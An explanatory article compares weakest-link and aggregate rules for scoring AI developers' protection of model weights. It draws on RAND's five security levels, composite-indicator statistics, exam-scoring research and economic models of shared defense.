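# Weakest-link and aggregate scoring of AI model-weight security

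## Model weights, security controls and RAND's five levels

Weakest-link scoring and aggregate scoring are two rules for judging how well an AI developer protects its models from theft. A developer relies on dozens of separate security controls, from login rules to locked doors, and an assessor has to combine the results for each into a single judgement. Weakest-link scoring rates the developer by its worst unmet control. Aggregate scoring adds up or averages the controls it meets, so strength in one area can offset a gap in another. A developer can therefore score very well under aggregate scoring and still fail under weakest-link scoring. The choice of rule matters for model weights because a developer cannot get them back once someone has copied them. A common standard for protecting weights is the set of five security levels that RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, published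 in 2024.

### Model weights and why theft is permanent

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, which runs to terabytes for the largest models. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The final numbers are the model weights, and they hold what the model has learned to do. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) called the weights "massive matrices" that mostly sit in specialized facilities full of AI chips.

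RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) focuses on model weights because they contain the results of all the expensive parts of building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief needs very little of the chips, data and know-how that a rival would need to reproduce such weights. RAND names two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model. The first is enough computing power to run it, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The second is the model's architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights.

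A developer can't undo the theft of its model weights, because the thief has a copy and can make more. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but stolen weights keep working even if the developer trains a better model. As Thiergart explained, the thief can also remove the model's safety training, and the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research ideas, explains that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file can be used immediately. Model weights had already leaked by 2024. RAND counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model and a second that arguably qualifies, citing press reports about language models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

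### What a control is

A security control is one specific measure against theft. RAND's lists contain well over a hundred. Four of them give an idea of the range:

- Staff who work with the weights, or with code that can reach them, log in with a physical security key as well as a password. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing the password still cannot get in.
- The weights stay on servers with built-in access control and never on laptops. This is less obvious than it sounds. Thiergart remarked in May 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own machines.
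- At least two people approve any change to sensitive code, so that one dishonest or compromised employee cannot quietly open a way out.
- The server that holds the weights can send out only a trickle of data.

Limiting how fast data can leave the server works because the weight file is so big. In one of RAND's examples, the server can output 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model, so stealing the whole file would take centuries. RAND warns against taking such calculations at face value. A model often still performs well after its weights are compressed to four bits each, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own, so RAND advises setting the limit as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is.

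For convenience, the rest of this discussion treats each control as either met or unmet, which is a simplification. The entries on RAND's lists also differ greatly in size. One requires screens to lock after a short period of inactivity, while another requires implementing an entire US government standard for contractors who handle sensitive information. Counting controls gives these two equal weight unless the scorer chooses otherwise.

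### Attacks, attackers and levels

How much a control is worth depends on who is attacking. RAND's researchers, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and combed the literature for ways in which someone could steal weights. They ended up with 38, which they sorted into nine categories:

1. running unauthorized code on the developer's machines
2. compromising existing passwords and other credentials
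3. undermining the access control system itself
4. bypassing that system altogether, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights
5. attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
6. unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and leaked electromagnetic signals
7. unauthorized physical access
8. attacks through suppliers
9. human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion, planted employees and the like

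The list runs from ordinary phishing to a military takeover of the data center. RAND included an attack only if there was evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

RAND then defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. It based them on the people, time and money behind a single operation, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker class with the same number.

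| Level | Attacker class | Scale of one operation | Definition of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
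| SL4 | OC4, leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Likely stops most standard operations by such groups |
| SL5 | OC5, the most capable states at full effort | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most of these top-priority operations |

RAND puts disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs together in OC3, though they have little in common, because a solid defense against either costs about the same. The wording of the definitions weakens at higher security levels, from an SL1 system that "can likely thwart" the attacker to an SL5 system that someone could plausibly claim thwarts most operations.

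RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives every attack a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each attacker class, based on a rough average of expert opinion. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding against an average technology company, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Success means real progress toward obtaining the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. Controls against an attack are introduced at the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that attack.

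Bribing an employee, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 4 for OC3, so defenses against it begin at SL3. An armed break-in first scores above 1 at OC4, so defenses against it begin at SL4. Social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, already scores 3 for amateurs, so defenses against it begin at SL1. The rule tolerates some risk, since an attack with a 15 percent chance of success still scores 1, and RAND points out that the risk adds up over many attempts. RAND used the rule only as a starting point. It then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds, partly to account for how controls depend on each other, and says this process relied on judgement without a strict formula.

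### Two meanings of "level"

Saying that a developer "is at SL3" can mean that crime syndicates and insiders who try to steal the weights will likely fail. It can also mean that the developer meets RAND's SL3 benchmark, a list of controls estimated to be the minimum for that outcome. An assessor can check each control on the list but can't confirm the outcome that way, because it is a prediction about attacks, most of which have not happened yet.

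A developer might stop OC3 attackers with controls that differ from RAND's list, and RAND allows for organizations "achieving similar goals in a slightly different way". A developer might also implement every item and still lose its weights, because meeting a minimum doesn't guarantee security and RAND's estimate of that minimum could be wrong, though it is hard to say how wrong it could be. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

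The difference is clearest at SL5. In 2024 RAND wrote that no one could yet achieve this level because some of its listed controls still had to be developed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a purpose-built facility for running trained models at SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the level. RAND's intended outcome is a system that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The new standard keeps that outcome almost word for word but changes the list of things a developer has to do to achieve it.

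Every scoring rule based on met and unmet controls therefore measures the benchmark. A rule can do this well and still produce scores that track the outcome poorly.

### All the controls, or most of them?

The benchmarks are cumulative. From SL2 up, each begins with an entry requiring all controls from the levels below it, such as SL2's "The organization has implemented all controls from SL1". Excluding those entries, RAND's overview lists 26 controls for SL1, then adds 40 for SL2, 40 for SL3, 41 for SL4 and 17 for SL5. A developer must therefore satisfy 106 entries to meet the SL3 benchmark and 164 to meet SL5.

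Those totals overstate the number of separate tasks, because some entries are stricter versions of earlier ones. At SL1 the developer installs software updates on its devices within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. At SL2 the limit for personal devices is seven days, and at SL3 it is two days for critical updates. But most entries have no stricter version at higher levels, so a company can build an SL4 monitoring system and still lack an SL2 control such as supplier vetting.

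Taken literally, "all controls" means that a developer missing one SL1 control would not meet the benchmark for SL2 or any higher level, whatever else it had done. RAND also gives a reason to be strict. Separate attacks can be separate paths to the weights, so closing one path does not close another.

But the same report also uses looser language. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and means them to guide security teams, not overrule them. Organizations can use the benchmarks to see whether they "roughly meet the threshold" of a level or "consistently" fall short of what experts expect. A single gap would hardly count as falling short consistently. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, but accepts that a developer in a hurry may have to start early on the slow parts of a higher level.

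The disclaimer has some merit. In a separate study of how sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security rules, RAND identified four elements that a compliance regime needs: institutions with the leadership and capacity to run it, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks amount to a first draft of the requirements. They don't include an inspection process, so RAND had no pressing need to decide how inspectors should treat an organization that narrowly misses a benchmark.

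RAND also does not provide what a scoring formula would need. It sets no passing mark, names no controls that a developer may skip, and does not rank the controls within a level by importance. The lack of ranking may be because the experts interviewed agreed more readily on which controls belonged in a benchmark than on which ones contributed most to security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also left their own lists unranked in 2026, arguing that priorities depend on each organization's circumstances. That is reasonable advice for a security team deciding what to do next, but it is less helpful to an outsider who has to grade the team's work, and outsiders already use RAND's levels to rate companies.

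Suppose that a benchmark has 50 controls and a developer meets 49 of them. Its data centers have guards, its weights stay on servers, and two people approve every sensitive change, but it lacks the hardware login key. An assessor who counts controls gives the developer 98 percent, which is the share of controls met rather than the probability of stopping an attacker. Under the cumulative clause as written, a second assessor finds that the developer has not met the benchmark.

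## The scoring rules and how they rank the same developers differently

The two assessors in that example disagree because they put the same 50 results through different formulas. Each control gets a value of 1 if the developer meets it and 0 if not, which gives values x₁, …, xₙ for n controls. The average, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, is 0.98 here. Weakest-link scoring takes the smallest value, min(x₁, …, xₙ), which is 0 because of the missing login key. Several other rules fall between these two, and a developer's ranking can depend heavily on which rule the assessor picks.

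### The rules and their formulas

A weighted average lets some controls count for more than others. The assessor gives each control a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The plain average is the special case in which every weight equals 1/n.

Under a sum with a pass mark, a developer passes if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ is at least some number T. With 50 controls and a pass mark of 45, a developer can lack any five controls and still pass, even if those five matter most. Raising the pass mark to 50 makes the rule identical to weakest-link scoring.

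An assessor who dislikes that indifference can name a few knock-out controls. The score is still the average, but a developer that misses any of these controls can score no higher than a cap c. Setting c to 0 fails such a developer outright. According to *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, trainers in Nigeria applied a rule of this kind to health workers learning to insert hormonal contraceptive devices. Their checklist had 62 items, and a trainee needed 80 percent on the ordinary steps but 100 percent on the critical ones.

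The geometric mean multiplies the values and takes the nth root, (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n). The harmonic mean is n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ). If every value is 0 or 1, neither mean gives more information than the minimum, because a single 0 makes the product 0 and the harmonic mean approaches 0 as any value approaches 0. Both means become useful when the assessor sorts the controls into categories and scores each category by the share of its controls that the developer meets.

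Suppose a developer meets 90 percent of the controls on its network, 90 percent of those on its buildings and 30 percent of those on its staff. The category scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. All the means above belong to one family, the power mean:

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how much the low scores count. At p = 1 the formula is the plain average, and as p falls the result moves toward the lowest score.

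| p | Name | Score for 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.70 |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric mean | 0.62 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.54 |
| −5 | No common name | 0.37 |
| Approaching −∞ | Minimum | 0.30 |

So weakest-link scoring and averaging are two points on one scale, and an assessor can choose any point between them. The points differ in compensation, which is how much a strong result can offset a weak one. For example, a developer that scores 0.7 in all three categories gets 0.7 overall under every rule in the table. If its staff score drops to 0.3, the other two scores must each rise to 0.9 to bring the average back to 0.7. The geometric mean would require 1.07 in each and the harmonic mean 2.1, but scores cannot exceed 1. Under the minimum, the overall score stays at 0.3 however high the other two rise.

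Statisticians who rank countries have faced the same choice for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with another that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic average of 6, though the handbook calls their social conditions obviously very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The training slides *Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019) describe the arithmetic average as having "perfect (and constant) substitutability", meaning that a point gained on one indicator makes up for a point lost on any other.

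The OECD handbook treats the geometric mean as a compromise between rules that let gains on one dimension make up for losses on another and rules that do not. If the analyst decides that gains must not make up for losses, the handbook advises against both the average and the geometric mean. RAND takes that position on categories of attack. For example, it holds that extra investment against unauthorized code does not compensate for gaps in physical security. If RAND is right, an average across attack categories is hard to defend.

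For a sum to be a sound measure, the OECD notes, the trade-off between any two indicators must also stay the same whatever the values of the others. The handbook's counterexample is a mix of acidifying pollutants that harms plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Security controls interact as well. Two of RAND's SL2 controls are a log of every sensitive interaction with the weights and qualified security staff who are always available. The log is worth much less to a developer with nobody to read it, but an average gives the same credit for it either way.

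### Developers A and B

The rules can also rank developers in opposite orders. In a simplified benchmark with ten controls at each level from SL1 to SL4, Developer A might meet every control through SL3 but none at SL4. Developer B might meet seven of the SL4 controls and all the lower-level ones except one at SL2.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 40 controls | 75% | 90% | B |
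| Pass mark of 80% | Fail | Pass | B |
| Floor level | SL3 | SL1 | A |
| Floor level, with one gap allowed per level | SL3 | SL3 | Tie |
| Average, capped at 50% if the SL2 control that B lacks is unmet | 75% | 50% | A |
| Geometric mean of the four level scores | 0 | 0.89 | B |
| Minimum over all 40 controls | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The floor level is the highest level at which a developer meets every control of that level and all lower ones. It applies the minimum one level at a time, starting from the lowest and stopping at the first level with an unmet control. Taking the minimum over all 40 controls at once is much cruder, since it gives A and B the same 0 as a developer that has done nothing. The geometric mean also gives A an odd result, because A's zero at SL4 makes its overall score 0 even though A completed three levels and may never have aimed for SL4.

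B's floor level depends heavily on the one missing control. If a single gap is allowed per level, B rises from SL1 to SL3. A strict reader of RAND's cumulative clause would not allow the gap, but someone relying on RAND's phrase about roughly meeting a threshold might.

A weighted average puts A ahead only if the one SL2 control that A meets and B lacks outweighs the seven SL4 controls that B meets and A lacks. Giving each control 4 points at SL1, 3 at SL2, 2 at SL3 and 1 at SL4 still leaves B ahead, by 94 percent to 90. A leads if each control counts ten times as much as one at the next level up, but the weighted average then behaves much like a floor level.

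The cap in the table applies only if someone designated the missing control as a knock-out in advance. If B lacks hardware login keys, an assessor could well have done so. If B instead lacks a routine for disposing of printed papers, which is also on RAND's SL2 list, probably nobody would have made that a knock-out control, and B would keep its 90 percent. B's floor level is SL1 in either case.

These rules can rank two developers in opposite orders only when each meets a requirement that the other does not. If one developer meets everything the other meets and more, every rule ranks it at least as high.

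### How the list is written

An average score depends on how finely a benchmark divides its requirements. RAND's SL3 benchmark has a single entry for advanced red-teaming, in which experts attack the developer's systems on its behalf to find weaknesses. That entry has six sub-points, including an elite external team, substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. A developer that does none of this but meets the other 39 controls added at SL3 scores 97.5 percent. If RAND had listed the six sub-points separately, the same developer would score 39 out of 45, or about 87 percent, with the same security.

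Splitting a control can even reverse a ranking. If B's missing SL2 control were split into eight, A would meet 37 of the 47 controls and B would meet 36. Splitting a control changes neither the minimum nor the floor level, provided that meeting the original control required meeting every part.

Adding a control can lower a developer's floor level much more than its average. Suppose the simplified benchmark gains an eleventh SL1 control, an automatic screen lock, which developer A lacks. A's average falls from 75 to 73 percent, but its floor level drops from SL3 to none, because A no longer completes SL1. This is a realistic example, since RAND's SL1 list includes screen locks. Under weakest-link scoring, missing the least important control on the list can determine a developer's level, so users of the rule have good reason to keep the list short.

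Repeated entries cause a related problem. RAND includes zero trust, the practice of checking every access request even when it comes from inside the network, at each level from SL1 to SL4, in progressively stricter versions. In an average over all levels, a developer that stops at the first version loses credit three times for what is arguably one shortcoming. The OECD warns of such double counting and says the usual remedy is to give correlated indicators less weight, but it advises considering their content as well as the statistics. In one index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the OECD's handbook still left open whether they measured the same thing.

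A plain average also gives more influence to categories with more controls. Of the 40 controls that RAND adds at SL2, 17 protect the network and other assets apart from the weights, 8 protect the weights directly, and 4 concern personnel. General network security therefore has more than twice the influence of weight security, though the purpose of the whole list is to protect the weights. Nobody chose that ratio, which results from how many controls each category needed.

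An assessor who tried to fix this by scoring each of the nine SL2 headings separately and averaging the scores would create a new distortion. The heading for the security team's capacity holds only one control, which would count for 11 percent of the total, 17 times as much as any single network control. The OECD notes more generally that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it can disguise the lack of any evidence for choosing others.

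An assessor who adds graded measurements, such as how many days a developer takes to install updates and how many people can reach the weights, must first convert them to a common scale. Tofallis shows in *Add or Multiply?* that different conversions lead to markedly different rankings, and that multiplying the measurements avoids the problem. Scoring each control as met or unmet also avoids it, but doesn't record how well the developer meets each control.

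### Who decides the weights

Giving important controls more weight requires knowing which ones are important, and RAND's experts disagreed about that more than about which controls to include, especially at higher security levels. For example, some experts thought that limiting how fast data can leave the servers holding the model weights was an incredibly useful defense that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive. The first group would presumably give this control a large weight in the score and the second a weight near zero, so an average of the two would reflect neither group's view.

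The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations, which let a security team see and control what happens on its systems. They also agreed on confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a computer is processing it, as a strategic next step. This agreement might justify extra weight for a few entries, but it is far from enough to set weights for all 164.

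The standard methods for collecting weights from experts don't scale to a list this long. In one, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists cause "serious cognitive stress". In another, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the indicators two at a time, which would take 13,366 comparisons for 164 entries. A practical scheme would probably have experts weight a handful of categories and give the controls within each category equal weight, which brings back the grouping problem.

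The choice of scoring method can change a ranking considerably. The OECD ranked 23 countries on technological achievement using the same data and several sets of weights. South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights from pairwise comparison, while Norway fell from twelfth to sixteenth. Finland came first with every set, so a country with a strong enough all-round record can rank first under any reasonable weighting, but the order of the countries below it depended partly on the method.

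Even agreed weights may not mean what the experts intended. In an average, they determine how much of one control can make up for the lack of another. If hardware login keys have three times the weight of each of three minor controls, a developer can drop the keys, add the three minor controls and keep its score. An expert who calls login keys three times as important has not necessarily agreed to that trade. The OECD describes this mismatch as inherent in both the average and the geometric mean, and says that weights express importance only under a rule that doesn't let strength in one area offset weakness in another.

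Weakest-link scoring requires deciding which controls to list, but not how to weight them. This is an advantage at SL1 and SL2, where RAND's experts largely agreed on which controls to include, and a smaller one at SL4 and SL5. But experts who agree that a control is good practice may not agree that lacking it should determine a developer's whole rating.

### When the assessor makes mistakes

The comparison so far assumes that assessors make no mistakes, but real assessors misread documents, interview the wrong person or check a system while it is down for repair. Suppose a developer meets all 50 controls on a list, and the assessor has a 2 percent chance of wrongly judging each one unmet, independently of the others. The chance of no mistakes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, so a fully compliant developer fails an all-or-nothing test nearly two times in three. Its expected average score drops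 by only two points, to 98 percent, because the assessor makes an average of one mistake across the 50 controls.

A compliant developer is less likely to pass a longer list. At the same error rate, it has a 12 percent chance of passing the 106 entries of RAND's SL3 benchmark and a less than 4 percent chance of passing the 164 entries for SL5. For a compliant developer to pass a 50-item list 95 percent of the time, the assessor could be wrong about only one control in a thousand.

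Tolerating a few gaps helps the compliant developer pass, but it also lets real gaps through, because mistaken and true entries look the same on the score sheet. With a pass mark of 48 out of 50, the compliant developer passes about 92 percent of the time. A developer with one real gap passes 74 percent of the time, even if the assessor never overlooks that gap, and one with two real gaps passes 38 percent of the time.

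It works better to have a second assessor, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, re-examine every control marked unmet. A compliant developer then loses a mark only if both assessors are wrong. The chance of that is 0.04 percent per control, and the compliant developer passes the all-or-nothing test 98 percent of the time. The drawback is that a real gap goes undetected if either assessor overlooks it. If each assessor overlooks a real gap 2 percent of the time, the second check roughly doubles the risk of missing it, to about 4 percent, which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

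These figures assume that assessors' errors are independent. In practice, an assessor who misunderstands how a company manages passwords might wrongly fail five related controls together. If errors cluster like this while the error rate stays the same, more assessments contain no errors, so a compliant developer's chance of passing would be above 36 percent. The second assessor would also help less if both relied on the same misleading document.

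### What examiners have learned

Schools and medical faculties have studied this problem far more than security assessors have, under the names compensatory scoring (averaging or adding) and conjunctive scoring (every part required). In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a 2006 guide for educators, Zieky and Perie give the example of a student who needs 26 points in geometry and 30 in algebra and scores 20 and 36. The total is exactly the required 56, so the student passes under compensatory scoring and fails under conjunctive scoring. They consider compensatory scoring generally more reliable because it uses one long set of questions instead of several short ones. They argue that when a student has to pass every part, the least reliable part controls the result.

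Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and one practical exam. They used the reliability of each exam to estimate how many students were truly below standard and how often the results would misjudge students. About 3.5 percent of competent students would fail at least one exam, compared with at most 2 percent on any single exam. Overall, 5.3 percent of students would fail although only 2.3 percent were below standard, and only 36 percent of those who failed would deserve to.

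That last figure looks bad in large part because so few students were below standard. When almost everyone is competent, even a small error rate produces more wrongful failures than deserved ones. The mix could be very different among AI developers. If half the developers assessed on the 50-item list were compliant and half had one real gap, about 61 percent of the failures would be correct, even with the error rate that fails most compliant developers.

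The strict rule also caught about 82 percent of the students below standard, whereas each exam alone caught only about two thirds of its own weak candidates. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the combined decision scored 0.49, almost the same as the best single exam. Including the least reliable exam therefore did not make the combined decision as unreliable as that exam. Möltner and colleagues concluded that the claim that the weakest part dominates needs more careful evaluation.

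Heidelberg allows two retakes of each exam, which nearly reversed the balance of errors. Wrongful failures fell to about 0.2 percent of competent students, but more than half of those below standard eventually passed, assuming nobody learned anything between attempts. Exam results vary more between attempts than repeated inspections of a lock or a login system do, so reassessing a control should lead to fewer wrongful passes. Still, a developer that could request new assessments until it passed one would benefit in the same way.

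How much the choice of rule matters depends on how close the candidates are to the pass marks. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* (2024), 13 trainee surgeons performed a different procedure at each of eight stations. Nine passed on their overall score, and the number stayed at nine when they also had to pass half the stations. Only one passed all eight. By contrast, in *Analysis of OSCE-based clinical competency assessment among critical care medicine residents* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 171 of 175 trainee doctors in China's Zhejiang province passed an exam that required at least 80 points at each of seven stations.

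Scores for 20 of the 21 pairs of stations in Zhejiang were only weakly related, so the seven stations were not all measuring the same skill. But the median score at each station ranged from 85 to nearly 94, so most candidates had points to spare. Developers can build similar margins. If software updates must be installed within 14 days, a company that usually takes three days will rarely miss the limit by accident, while one that usually takes 13 often will.

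*Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* (2025) describes a split in health care education, where teachers often believe strongly that a student should pass every paper, while statistical analysis tends to favor compensatory scoring. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since reliability means that a candidate would get the same result again, and a rule can reliably pass people who lack an essential skill.

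Zieky and Perie prefer to let strengths offset weaknesses in many academic subjects, but they make an exception for tests of English as a second language. They argue that reading English very well should not make up for being unable to speak it. A missing login key is like being unable to speak if an attacker then needs only a stolen password to reach the weights. If the attacker still faces three other barriers, the missing key is more like a poor mark in geometry, which better marks elsewhere can offset.

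## Economic models of weakest-link and total-effort defense

Economists came to the same choice of formulas by studying public goods, such as flood barriers, which benefit a whole group whether or not each member helped to supply them. They had traditionally assumed that the amount supplied is the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people pursue one large prize and a single success is enough for all.

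The rule affects how much people free-ride, or enjoy the good while others provide it. Hirshleifer found that the resulting shortfall is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule than under a simple sum, and larger under the best-shot rule. Someone who neglects one link weakens the whole chain, and no neighbor can make up for it. Hirshleifer thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior, since a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty.

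Laboratory experiments support the theory, at least when people can see what others have done. In *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989), participants who chose in turn behaved much as predicted under all three rules. Those who chose simultaneously only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

### Who does the work when two teams share a defense

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied these rules to computer security, using a city wall as the illustration. The city's safety might depend on the total effort of the builders, on the height of the wall at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. Each agent i chooses an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system holds. Its expected payoff is

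P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

P is the probability that the system holds. It rises with F, but each further unit of F adds less. F combines the two efforts in one of three ways:

- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂)
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂)

Suppose the agents are a network team and a facilities team at one company, and the system holds with probability P = F/(1 + F). The system always fails with no effort, holds half the time when F = 1, and holds 75 percent of the time when F = 3. Each team's effort costs it 1 per unit. If the system holds, the network team gains 16 and the facilities team gains 9.

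A team working alone adds effort until the benefit of a little more equals its cost. The slope of P is 1/(1 + F)², so a team that gains v stops when v/(1 + F)² = 1, or F = √v − 1. The network team therefore stops at 3 and the facilities team at 2.

Under total effort, suppose both teams start at 1.5. The total of 3 is more than the facilities team finds worthwhile, so it cuts back and the network team makes up the difference, until the network team supplies all 3 units. Varian proves that, in general, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort. With 3 units, the system holds 75 percent of the time. The two teams' combined gain is 25, so the best total for them jointly is √25 − 1 = 4, which would raise the figure to 80 percent.

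Under the weakest-link rule, effort beyond the other team's is wasted, so each team matches the other up to its own limit. Any shared level from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither team gains by changing its effort alone. The maximum is 2 because that is the limit of the facilities team, which has the lower ratio of benefit to cost. Both teams prefer 2 to any lower level, and Varian takes it as the likely outcome. A manager could do slightly better by having both teams supply about 2.54.

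Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the keener agent doing all the work. That is one equilibrium with these numbers. In another, the facilities team supplies 2 and the network team nothing. Raising the probability from 67 to 75 percent is worth only 1.33 to the network team, which would have to spend 3 because under best shot it can't build on the other team's 2.

| Rule | Efforts the teams choose (network, facilities) | System holds | Best joint plan | System holds |
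|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3 and 0 | 75% | 4 in total | 80% |
| Weakest link | Equal, from 0 to 2 | 0% to 67% | 2.54 each | 72% |
| Best shot | 3 and 0, or 0 and 2 | 75% or 67% | 4 from one team | 80% |

The order of moves also matters. Under total effort, if the network team can commit first, it will choose 0 because it knows the facilities team will then supply 2. This leaves the network team better off but the system less secure, at 67 percent. Under the weakest-link rule, moving in turn helps because the first team can choose 2 and expect the other to match it.

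Varian also asks what penalties would produce the best joint result. Under total effort, it is enough to fine the agent that can reduce the risk most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, making agents pay for failures doesn't work in general. A court has to set a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. In this example that level would be 2.54, and each team would have reason to meet it if the other did. Neither would have reason to exceed it, just as a developer facing a fixed list of required controls has no reason to do more than the list requires.

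### More agents

Adding agents can lower security under the weakest-link rule and raise it under total effort. Suppose a third team joins that also gains 16 but whose effort costs 4 per unit. It would supply only 1 unit on its own, so the best weakest-link equilibrium falls from 2 to 1 and the system holds only half the time. Total effort doesn't change, because the network team was already supplying all of it. If the newcomer instead gains 36 and its effort costs 1 per unit, it supplies 5 units under total effort and the system holds 83 percent of the time, while the best weakest-link equilibrium stays at 2.

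A larger group is likely to include both more willing and more reluctant members. Varian concludes that as agents with different costs join, systems become more reliable under total effort and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. If all the agents are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the best result for the group, whatever its size, though the agents may not reach it.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?* (2008), looked at this problem in larger groups, and gave each player a second option called self-insurance. Protection lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while self-insurance, such as keeping backups, lowers the loss if it does. A player's payoff is

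M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

M is the player's initial wealth, p the chance of an attack and L the loss. The player chooses protection e and self-insurance s, each from 0 to 1, at unit costs b and c. H combines all players' protection levels, for instance as their average or minimum.

Suppose the expected loss pL is 100 and full protection costs b = 20. If H is the average, a player in a group of N gets only 1/N of the benefit of its own protection. It protects itself only if pL exceeds bN, so nobody does in a group of five or more. A central planner would still have everyone protect, as long as self-insurance costs more than 20.

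If H is the minimum and full self-insurance costs 40, players accept a shared level of protection only if it is above 0.75. Below that, they would rather insure and stop protecting. This makes large groups fragile. If each of 50 players has a 1 percent chance of dropping protection altogether, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one does, which makes protection pointless for the rest. Grossklags and colleagues argue that even a slight rumor of one defection can cause this collapse.

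Self-insurance is a poor substitute for protection when the asset is a weight file, because a backup doesn't affect the thief's copy. Releasing a better model soon after a theft might reduce the developer's commercial loss, but it could leave everyone else worse off, because a developer with less to lose has less reason to pay for protection.

### Several developers with comparable models

In the games described so far, all players share one level of protection. Grossklags and colleagues also introduced a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker hits only the least protected player. This game fits a thief who wants a good model and does not much care whose it is.

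This game has no stable set of fixed choices. The least protected player can escape that position by spending slightly more than the next one, and a player far above the minimum can save money by reducing its protection. In equilibrium, each player therefore chooses its level of protection at random, so its rivals cannot predict it.

Suppose three developers hold comparable models, an attack is certain, and a theft would cost the victim $100 million. Suppose also that self-insurance is too expensive to be worthwhile. In the equilibrium that Grossklags and colleagues derive, each developer spends a random amount between zero and $100 million, with an average of about $67 million. Together they spend $200 million on average, and the thief still takes one of the models. A planner who minimized the developers' total costs would have one of them spend nothing and the other two barely more than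 nothing. One model would still be stolen, but the developers would save almost all of the $200 million.

A planner concerned with the public could not accept that solution, because if the models are comparable, the thief gets much the same capabilities from any of them. The developers are in a weakest-target game, in which each needs only to be harder to rob than a rival. The public's safety follows the weakest-link rule, since it depends on how hard the least protected developer is to rob. Some of what a developer spends to be better protected than its rivals therefore does not make the public safer.

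Grossklags and colleagues suggest that a planner could use a honeypot, a decoy system built to be attacked, instead of sacrificing a player. This may work less well for weights, since a thief can run a stolen model to see how good it is.

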